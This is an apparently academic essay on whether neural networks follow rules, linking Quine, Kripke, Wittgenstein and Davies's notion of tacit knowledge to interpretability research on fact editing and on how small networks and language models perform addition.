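Many philosophers and linguists think that a system follows a rule only if something inside it corresponds to the rule and produces its behaviour. On this view, saying that a system acts "because of the rule" means that this inner part causes the behaviour. Two systems could therefore give the same answers to every question even though only one of them is following the rule.

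### Fitting and guiding

The usual terms for this difference, "fit" and "guide", come from the American philosopher Quine, who distrusted the view. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagined two schools in Denmark where boys learn English. One school uses an old-fashioned grammar that owes much to Latin, and the other uses a simpler one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine supposes that the grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they accept exactly the same strings of words as English sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit everything that any of the boys says, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though neither guides them.

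Behaviour fits a rule when it accords with the rule, as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. A rule guides behaviour when it is a cause of that behaviour, and Quine added that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers had proposed something in between, that rules of grammar guide native speakers who can't state them. One of two equivalent grammars might then be right and the other wrong, depending on which was in the speakers' minds.

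Quine agreed that anyone who can produce endlessly many new sentences must have some habit of building them out of parts. But he was puzzled by the idea of an unconscious preference between two grammars that allow the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides "picked up the parcel" into "picked up" and "the parcel", and the other divides it into "picked" and "up the parcel". Asking speakers which parts are real doesn't help, because the linguist still needs a test of what counts as a real part. Quine suggested that speakers' readiness to turn one sentence into another might be relevant evidence. For instance, English speakers happily change "picked up the parcel" to "picked the parcel up", and linguists could argue about which division explains this better. He allowed that evidence might convince him, but he wanted Chomsky's side to say what it would be.

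Chomsky holds that a grammar describes something real in the speaker. *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, by McNally and McNally, sets out the version he developed in the late 1970s and 1980s. In this version, every child is born with a language faculty in the same initial state. It contains principles common to all languages, along with parameters, which work like switches that experience sets. One parameter determines whether a verb comes before the words that complete it, as in English "gave the book", or after them, as in Japanese. A child who hears enough English ends up with the English setting, and a grammar is true of her if it describes the state her faculty has reached. This explains what would make one of Quine's two grammars the right one, but a linguist still needs a way to find out which one it is.

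### Between conformity and a written rule

The philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three grades of knowing a rule: mere conformity, tacit knowledge and explicit representation. He worked out the middle grade in a 1990 paper on neural networks. Budding (2025) explains his account and applies it to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

A system merely conforms to a rule when it accords with the rule and does nothing more. Budding mentions a network that labelled pictures of horses correctly. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it was responding to a watermark, which was on every picture of a horse in the training collection. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test scores did not reveal the problem.

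Explicit representation is the strongest grade. Some older artificial intelligence programs, such as Cyc, store written statements. The program finds the relevant statement and applies it, and a person with access to the stored statements can read what the program uses.

Tacit knowledge lies between these. Nobody has written the rule down in the system, but the system has an internal causal structure that matches it. Davies set three conditions:

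- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as numerals stand for numbers.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs show a common pattern, one mechanism is involved in producing them all. Davies calls it a causal common factor.
- Syntactic structure: inputs that belong to the same pattern share a physical property, and this property brings the common mechanism into play. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

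Two boxes that add 2 to any whole number from 0 to 99 show what the conditions require. The card box contains a hundred cards, one for each number, each with the answer written on it. The gear box contains a wheel that the user sets to a number and a gear that turns the wheel two places further. Both boxes give the same answer for every number in this range, so we can't tell them apart by their answers. If we open them, we can rewrite the card for 46 or replace the gear with one that turns the wheel three places.

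| Change | Answer for 46 | Answer for 71 | Answer for 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (either box) | 48 | 73 | 92 |
| Card box: new card for 46 | 49 | 73 | 92 |
| Gear box: new gear | 49 | 74 | 93 |

The new card affects one answer, while the new gear affects all hundred. In the gear box, the numerals stand for numbers, every input is a position of the same wheel, and every position engages the same gear. The gear box therefore meets all three conditions for the rule "add 2". The card box doesn't, because each of its answers has a separate cause.

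Budding uses this kind of contrast to answer Quine. Even if two systems behave alike, an intervention can show that their answers have different causes. The contrast also partly meets the demand in §149 of the *Philosophical Investigations* for a way to identify an inner state apart from what it does, because we can open the box and find the gear before giving it any sums.

Causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern. A box with one gear for odd numbers and another for even ones has a common cause for each group, but none for "add 2" as a whole. We could build a larger gear box that behaves like Wittgenstein's pupil, with a switch that brings in a four-place gear at 1000. Below 1000, it passes every test that an ordinary gear box passes, including the replaced-gear test. To predict that it will go from 1000 to 1004, we would have to find the switch. Looking inside can therefore settle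 a question that a finite run of answers leaves open, provided we look at the parts that matter for the untested cases.

Some philosophers doubt that tacit knowledge is knowledge. As Budding notes, a speaker may have it without the concepts needed to state the rule. She may also be unaware of it, and it may affect only how she forms sentences, whereas a belief can affect many things she does. Budding leaves this dispute aside and asks only whether the inner structure explains behaviour. But the dispute matters for whether the system follows a rule in Child's sense, which requires the rule to be the speaker's reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke similarly thought that an answer to his sceptic must also show how someone who means plus is justified in answering 125. An inner structure could cause her answer without giving her any justification for it.

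### Whether networks can have tacit knowledge

Davies concluded that neural networks of the usual kind lack tacit knowledge because they fail the condition of syntactic structure. In such a network, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they all engage the same mechanism.

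Budding thinks this condition is too strict for language models, and she seems right. A vending machine has a single mechanism for accepting coins, although no two worn coins are alike. Her weaker condition requires only that inputs with similar meanings be close together in the network's internal space. A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Budding argues that this closeness makes the model process similar inputs in similar ways.

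In most language models, the first layer gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, and only later layers adjust it to the context. Two prompts that both name the Eiffel Tower may therefore meet even Davies's strict condition at the first layer. The weaker condition is needed for prompts that refer to the tower in different words. But closeness alone can't be enough, since 46 and 47 are similar numbers and an adder must still give different answers for them. Experiments are needed to find out whether similar inputs share a mechanism.

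For this, Budding relies on experiments that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They studied how language models complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". To find the parts involved, they disturbed the model's internal numbers until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored them step by step until the right answer came back. The results pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that these modules work like a store of keys and values, in which the pattern for "Space Needle" is a key that retrieves what the model has learned about it, such as its location.

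They then altered the weights of one module so that the key for the Eiffel Tower would bring up a different city, such as Rome. If the module is a causal common factor, the change should affect the model's answer however it is asked where the tower is, and leave its answers about other facts unchanged. The model usually gave the new answer when the prompt was reworded, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that at least some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

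She also reports a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places the tracing method had picked out. So a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the researchers made the change. This damages Budding's argument less than it seems to, because Davies requires a common cause, which could extend over several layers. If edits at several points each change the answer to every rewording, the rewordings probably share much of their route. A more serious worry is that an edit inserts a new association. Its success shows that the prompts have something in common that the new association can attach to, but the model may have produced "Paris" by several separate routes before the edit. The experiments that disturb and restore the original activity test this more directly, although they don't rule out such routes either.

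### One fact or a general rule

Even if the edits do reveal a common cause, it is a cause of the system giving the same answer to many wordings of one question, whereas the rule "add 2" requires different answers to different questions.

We could improve the card box so that "46 plus 2", "two more than 46" and "forty-six and two" all lead to the same card. Rewriting that card would then change all three answers and leave the answer for 71 the same. The improved box would score perfectly on both measures that Meng and colleagues used. It would have a causal common factor for each of its hundred facts, but nothing in it would correspond to adding 2.

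Budding can accept this, since she is explicitly concerned with representations of facts, and in Davies's terms the model is systematic relative to the pattern "prompts about where the Eiffel Tower is". However, she calls these representations semantic rules, which might lead a reader to think the evidence shows more than it does. In one of her examples, after an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model's output described people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to it. The new fact seems to have combined with other things the model had learned about Berlin, which suggests some general way of using facts about location, though a single example is weak evidence for this.

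To show that a network has tacit knowledge of a general rule, researchers would have to alter one part of it, predict how its answers to many different sums would shift, and confirm the prediction. The experiments on networks that do arithmetic come closer to this than the experiments that edit facts.

### Machines that bend, break or melt

Even a complete description of a machine's causal workings may leave out something that rule-following requires. In §193 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein notes that a machine's movements can seem to be in it from the start. Someone given a drawing of a machine can work out how its parts will move. When we use the drawing, or the machine itself, as a symbol of a certain way of moving, we forget that the parts could bend, break off or melt, though we remember this when we have to predict what an actual machine will do.

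Wittgenstein concludes that the movement of a machine as a symbol is predetermined in a different sense from the movement of an actual machine. A drawing of the machine determines how it is supposed to move, much as a rule determines the next number, but how it will move depends on the metal, which can give way. In §194 he suggests that people confuse the two senses when they imagine the possible movements as already present in the machine, like a shadow of the real ones.

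The gear box raises the same difficulty. Suppose one tooth of the gear is worn, so the box gives 63 when the user sets it to 60. It might be a faulty box for adding 2. But another factory could file down that tooth on purpose, to make a trick box for a party game. The two boxes could be physically identical, yet 63 would be a mistake in the first and correct in the second. Their internal structure explains why both give 63, but it can't explain this difference.

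Kripke objected to answering the sceptic by pointing to a machine that embodies addition. He argued that what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, and that a designer could even have intended the wires to melt. He also pointed out that a real machine is finite, so its behaviour fails to single out addition for the same reason that a person's dispositions do.

An appeal to the program avoids the problem of physical breakdown, but a program consists of symbols, and the sceptic can ask what they mean. Even very simple circuits have this problem, such as the one in this table, which takes in two voltages and gives out one.

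| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| low | low | low |

A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high can compute either "and" or "or", depending on what the voltages stand for. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes "and". If low stands for 1 and high for 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". We can't determine which it computes by measuring the circuit alone. We would have to know how the rest of the device, or the people who use it, treat the voltages.

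Davies's condition of semantic description assumes that this question has an answer. Budding notes that he doesn't explain in detail what it takes for an input or output to have a semantic description, and she doesn't try to either. For language models, she relies on the conventional meanings of words. That is reasonable, but those conventions belong to the people who speak the language. So tacit knowledge, though supposedly a matter of inner structure, also depends on a practice outside the network.

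### Chomsky's answer to Kripke

Kripke suggested in a footnote that his argument also threatens linguistics. If statements about rule-following neither state facts nor explain behaviour, linguists would have to rethink their idea of competence. Chomsky considered this the most interesting general criticism of his programme and devoted a chapter to it in 1986.

McNally and McNally illustrate the difficulty with a man whose English has always been normal. He suddenly says "I the book to John gave", and insists that he is building sentences as he always has. He may have the English setting and have made a slip, or he may always have had a deviant setting that puts verbs first except when he is talking about books. They argue that Chomsky has no more evidence for the first description than for the second, and that his account of the language faculty doesn't provide a state that would rule out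 the deviant setting.

Chomsky responded in part by denying that the rules of a person's language are prescriptive. He wrote that they "entail nothing about what Jones ought to do". Jones may have a good reason not to observe them, and they would still be his rules. McNally and McNally reply that if any utterance can be made to fit some private rule, correct and incorrect no longer differ.

This reply seems too quick. The claim that Jones has a certain setting is a hypothesis about his mind or brain, and other evidence, perhaps about how he learned the language or how injuries affect it, might favour one setting over another. McNally and McNally themselves say that it would be hasty to regard Chomsky's project as undermined. But linguists need to separate competence from performance, and both have causes in the same brain. A theory of the language faculty has to treat some of these causes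 as part of the faculty and the others as interference, much as we have to decide whether the worn tooth belongs to the design.

### Function, design and selection

A common reply is that the standard comes from what a thing is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, so a heart that only flutters is failing, even though its present structure makes it flutter. With the two gear boxes, we can appeal to design. The makers of one wanted a box that adds 2, and the makers of the other wanted a trick. This settles which box is faulty, but only by relying on what the makers had in mind, and Kripke's sceptic will ask what made it true that they had addition in mind.

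The philosopher Ruth Millikan tried to avoid this by appealing to natural selection, which involves no intentions. One of her examples is the male hoverfly, which turns in a particular way to intercept a passing female. Males that turned this way found mates, which is why today's males have the mechanism. A fly that turns the wrong way is therefore making a mistake by the standard its ancestors' success set, however its own nerves are connected. The sceptic can object that the ancestors made only finitely many turns, which also fit deviant rules. Millikan answers that the deviant part of such a rule did nothing to help the ancestors, so it does not help explain their success. This is a good answer if we may prefer the simpler explanation, as David Lewis needed to do in order to prefer plus to quus.

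A trained network has a similar history. Since training adjusted its weights to reduce its errors, we could say that the function of a part of the network is whatever that part did to reduce them. The resulting standard depends on how the training program measured error. If a network learned only from correct sums, giving the sum reduced its error within the training range. Training never penalised wrong answers beyond that range, so the history supports addition as the standard only if we also accept Millikan's preference for simpler explanations.

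Language models are a harder case. In the main part of their training, the error is the gap between the model's prediction and the word that actually comes next in a text. If most texts containing a sum give the same wrong answer, the training rewards that answer. Developers usually add further training that rewards correct or helpful answers, which introduces a second standard, and their intentions might supply a third. But nobody chose the individual weights, and the developers of a general language model may never have thought about the rule in question.

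These standards can conflict over a single output. Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it would answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. That answer is correct by the standard of their edit, but wrong by the standard of the original training and for a tourist planning a trip. Even if researchers could trace every step that leads to "Rome", they would still have to decide which standard to apply before they could call the answer a mistake.

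## What has been found inside networks that do arithmetic

Addition is Kripke's example of a rule, and since 2023 several groups have worked out in some detail how particular networks add. Some of these networks are tiny and only do addition, while others are general language models.

### Decoding and intervention

Researchers study a network's insides in two main ways. In decoding, they record the network's activity, meaning its internal numbers, on many problems and train a small program, called a probe, to predict some quantity from it. If a probe can predict from one layer's activity whether a sum needs a carry, that layer contains information about the carry. The other way is intervention, often by patching. Researchers run the network on 12 + 30, save its activity at some point, and insert it at the same point while the network processes 45 + 30. If the answer changes from 75 to 42,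 the inserted activity contained the first number, and the rest of the network was using it.

Decoding alone can mislead researchers. Suppose the wheel in the gear box also has numbers painted on its back. An inspector could read from them which number the user had set, but painting over them would not change the box's answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call decoding alone "merely correlational" for this reason. They contrast it with an experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about singular and plural from a language model's activity and found that the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

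### Adding angles on a circle

The networks that researchers understand best do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with p hours numbered from 0, the count returns to 0 after p − 1, so with p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the main network was trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of those right but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late success "grokking".

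Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number.
2. It combines these values for a and b to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), in line with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, and the highest score wins.

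Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4. One hour on this clock is 360/7, or about 51.4°. The angle for 5 is then 257.1° and the angle for 4 is 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°. Taking away a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. The scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(5 + 4 − c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

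On a clock with 113 hours, a single value of k gives some wrong answers scores very close to 1. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. If all five values counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

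Periodic patterns in the network's weights and activity first suggested this explanation, and interventions supported it. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whereas removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved performance. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) confirmed a similar structure in other small networks by keeping only the average and five selected frequencies of one part's activity.

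In Davies's terms, these networks are much closer to the gear box than to the card box, since the same few circles help to produce every answer. Researchers can also test all 12,769 sums, so there is no untested sum on which the network might depart from addition, as quus does. Kripke's sceptic can still ask what the network's inputs and outputs stand for.

The training of this network also bears on when a system begins to follow a rule. Wittgenstein thought one could date this for a pianola but not for a human pupil. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism for adding angles grew gradually while the network was still failing most new sums. Accuracy rose suddenly later, as training removed the answers the network had memorised. A teacher who saw only the answers would think that the network learned to add all at once, and would date this too late. Someone who watched the weights would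 see the mechanism form earlier, but could not pick out a single moment when the network began to add.

### Two methods with the same answers

Small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different method from the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks with p = 59. One was an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to add angles, which they call the Clock method. In the other, they fixed the weighting that a transformer normally adjusts to its input. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it then took the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. They call this the Pizza method.

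A clock face shows how a network can add two numbers by using their midpoint. The pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 each add up to 6 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line that joins 3 and 9. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the line the midpoint is on gives the sum. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10.

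Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. Under the Pizza method, the score of the correct answer should include the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Under the Clock method, the distance between the numbers should not affect the score. When the researchers limited the second network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Using several circles compensates for the weakness, because different pairs of numbers are opposite on each. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

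Quine asked what evidence could decide between two grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Zhong and colleagues had such evidence for two methods of addition, from scores and internal activity not visible in the final answers.

How many methods these networks use depends partly on how much detail the description of a method includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with different mechanisms for modular addition share a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Similarly, two children who write their carries in different places both use the school method of addition, though very detailed descriptions of their work would differ.

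### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models that had not been trained specifically to add. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 and Llama3.1-8B got 98. The researchers found that each model represents a number by its position on four circles and along a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10, and the circle that repeats every 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix.

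Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. They changed the first number of a sum, then inserted the point on their fitted helix for the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21 on average. Inserting the actual activity for that number raised it by 8.34, while using a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses about the first number. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock method, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines two angles into one, so their evidence is strongest for what happens before and after it.

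Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied the same Llama model on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" At layer 18, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and only afterwards converts 14 into February. Probes can also find a circle of months in its activity, but the model doesn't seem to get the answer by moving six places around this circle, even though the work on modular addition would suggest that method.

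Patching in both directions supports this. When the researchers inserted the activity for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the activity for six months after August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Even when the model had given the wrong month, the same technique revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. The circle of months that the probes detected does exist, but the addition doesn't appear to use it.

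Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the relevant part of layer 18, that help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that part cut it only to 86. The neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 18 + 4, the group with period 2 determines that the answer is even, and the group with period 10 determines that it ends in 2. This agrees well with Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles, although it comes from only one model.

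### Estimates, last digits and other shortcuts

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a part of the network that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two routes give 95. The researchers compared the activity of such parts across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

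The part for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, the model was predicting the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model gave 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" would not explain the part's role in this prediction.

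In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models rely on a large collection of such shortcuts, a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models and all four operations of arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. They examined the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation and matched 91 per cent of them to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, other neurons narrow the answer down to 158.

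To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons of several types that fit a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons that didn't fit it.

The 3,200 neurons can't each be storing the answer to one addition, because Llama3-8B takes in any number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and about 500,000 additions have a result in that range. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between memorising and using a robust algorithm.

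### Carrying in longer sums

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately, which requires handling carries, and worked out the algorithms it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. It used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction, which suggests that those parts form a real unit, not just a convenient way for researchers to divide up the original network.

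Arithmetic is messier inside general language models. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 addition problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from the left, so it has to choose each digit before writing the ones to its right. Children at school start from the right, so they can work out each carry before they need it.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The carry into the hundreds column, before rounding down, is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6. A small error in estimating 1.51 doesn't change the carry. But if the true value is 0.99 and the model estimates 1.01, it carries 1 instead of 0, and the digit comes out one too high.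 The model's mistakes clustered where the true value was close to a whole number, as this explanation predicts. Probes could also read the correct digit from activity that led to a wrong one, and a method that compared the decoded column sums with the decoded carries corrected some of the answers.

Such errors in estimating the carry could be the interference that would let us count wrong answers as slips. They differ from tiredness in a person, though, because a network with fixed weights that always gives its highest-scoring output makes the same mistake every time it is given the same sum. What Wen and colleagues call noise is whatever makes the estimates less accurate on some sums than on others. Like the worn tooth in the gear box, this inaccuracy could count as interference with a good method or as a feature of a poor one.

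Attempts to control the carry directly have been less successful. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two interventions, changing the activity that seemed to represent the carry and moving short stretches of activity from one run to another. Neither supported a simple account of how the carry is computed. The paper notes that the information may still be present. The researchers may have changed the wrong part, or changed the right part in the wrong way.

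### The function and the procedure

A mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs, and a procedure is a way of getting from one to the other. The Clock and Pizza networks compute the same function by different procedures, as do a child counting on her fingers and a shopkeeper using an abacus.

"The rule for addition" can mean giving the sum, or it can mean adding the columns from the right and carrying. A network that uses angles to get the right sum for every input follows the first rule but not the second. People who object that a network "doesn't really add" because its method is strange seem to confuse the two, and by their standard the shopkeeper wouldn't be adding either.

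Knowing the procedure also helps us judge how a network would handle sums that nobody has checked. A network that computed quus would need a part like the switch in the larger gear box, and the procedure that Nanda and colleagues describe includes no such part.

It is harder to show that a language model's procedure gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums only up to 99 + 99, and Nikankin and colleagues tested only results up to 1,000. A circle that repeats every 100 can't distinguish 14 from 114. When Feucht and colleagues moved activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model sometimes answered 114 where they expected 14. They suggest this is because the model never needs the hundreds place for months. These mechanisms could be one step in a procedure for longer sums, as adding two digits is one step in the school method, or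 they could be useful only for small sums.

### Whether a patchwork contains a rule

A model that adds by combining shortcuts may still follow a rule, because some combinations of shortcuts are good procedures. Suppose a system always gets the last digit right and its rough estimate is always off by less than 5. The sum is then the only number that fits both the last digit and the estimate. For 36 + 59, if the estimate is 92, the only number ending in 5 within that distance is 95. If the estimate were 88, the system would answer 85, which is wrong by exactly 10. So a system that combines these shortcuts computes addition as long as its estimates stay within the margin, and researchers could check whether they do.

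The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe come with no such guarantee. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of some answers, and the model gives the correct answer if that answer's total is high enough. On the problems the model got wrong, the neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support. These problems had more heuristics on average, although Nikankin and colleagues first suspected that they had too few. A system like this has no clear boundary beyond which it stops adding, and it could fail on one sum and get the next one right.

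Davies's account allows an answer between yes and no. Each heuristic can be a common cause for its own pattern, such as subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, without being one for arithmetic as a whole. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are evidence of something more unified, because the same small group contributes to ordinary sums and to questions about months, weekdays and hours. These models seem to have partial tacit knowledge of addition, more than the card box but less than the gear box.

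People also combine partial methods when they add. An adult who sees 36 + 59 may think "about 95" and check that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and nobody would deny that she is adding. If she has doubts, she can also do the sum in columns. The experiments on small sums made the models answer immediately, so the results don't show whether the models also have a more general method they could use.

### Several explanations for the same experiments

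Research on language models allows more than one description of how they do arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported a trigonometric algorithm in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two models in which Nikankin and colleagues had earlier reported a bag of heuristics. Each group intervened on the models and got results that fit its own account.

The accounts probably differ less than they seem to. A neuron that is active when the first number is even responds to that number's position on the circle that repeats every 2. A neuron that promotes a range of results depends on their size, which the helix represents by the line and the largest circle. The disagreement is at least partly about whether to describe such neurons one at a time or by what they do together.

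Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why interventions often leave such questions open. A successful intervention shows that changing one part changes the output under the conditions tested, but not that this part is *the* mechanism or that it works the same way elsewhere. The evidence supports a class of explanations that the experiments so far can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet.

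The mathematics researchers use to analyse a network can also affect what they find. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn modular multiplication turn it into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which equals 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. These networks had seemed to use a more complicated method than networks that learn addition, because an analysis suited to addition showed their activity spread over many frequencies. What looks like a patchwork might therefore be an algorithm that nobody has recognised yet.

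The tools for studying large models add uncertainty. To study how a model computes 36 + 59, Anthropic's researchers traced steps in a "replacement model", which *Circuit Tracing* describes as substituting more interpretable parts for some of the original ones. These parts are trained to approximate the originals, so an explanation of the replacement may not be fully accurate for the model itself. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that teams who mapped the concepts in the same model got different results.

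This problem is more ordinary than Kripke's. Unlike his sceptic, a researcher who can't yet choose between two mechanisms lacks some of the facts. A better experiment may reveal them, as it did for the Clock and the Pizza and for the month questions.

How far such experiments will get with the largest models is uncertain. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neural networks are far easier to understand than most researchers had thought. He estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but thinks some of the enthusiasm went too far. Nikankin and colleagues had already matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to simple patterns, but whether those neurons together implement an algorithm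 remained disputed.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that his team at Anthropic was moving away from that goal. To judge whether a model follows the rule for addition, researchers need to explain only the parts that affect its sums, but in a large model they can seldom be sure that they have found all of them.

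## Conscious understanding and the rule a system states

A person doing a sum usually knows which rule she is following without having to examine her own thinking. She may feel that she knows how to go on, she may have decided to use a certain rule, and she can name the rule when someone asks. But people can also feel sure that they can go on and then get stuck, and they can name a rule that had nothing to do with how they reached their answer. Because the feeling, the decision and the statement normally occur together, it is easy to treat them as a single ground for saying that someone follows a rule.

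### "Now I can go on"

In §151 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B looks for the law of the series. B then exclaims "Now I can go on!" His understanding seems to have arrived in an instant, and Wittgenstein asks what arrived.

B may have tried out formulas until n² + n − 1 fitted the numbers, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have recognised the series, or simply continued it with a sensation of "that's easy!", like the quick breath of someone slightly startled. B could understand the series in any of these cases, so none of these experiences is necessary for understanding it.

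None of them is sufficient either, because the formula could occur to B without his understanding it, as a line of a song can come back to someone who doesn't know the language. If the formula entitles B to say that he can go on, this is because of the circumstances, such as his having learned algebra and used such formulas before. Wittgenstein also considers the idea that a hidden process accompanies every case of understanding, and asks why that process, even if somebody found it, should *be* the understanding. It is also hard to see how the process could be hidden from B if he says that he understands because he does.

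In §180, Wittgenstein suggests we could call B's words a signal instead of a description of his state of mind. We judge whether he used the signal correctly by what he does next. If he hesitates and can't continue, we may say that he was wrong, or that he could have gone on a moment ago and now can't. The second description would be natural if a fire alarm had just gone off.

### Reading with and without the feeling

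Wittgenstein next discusses reading, by which he means only turning print into speech or writing, or speech into writing, with or without understanding the text. Reading seems to have a characteristic feel. Suppose a man memorizes a Russian sentence and recites it while looking at the Cyrillic text, to make someone believe he can read it. He knows he isn't reading, and he has the sensations of someone who is cheating. It is therefore tempting to treat the conscious act of reading as the only real criterion for whether someone is reading.

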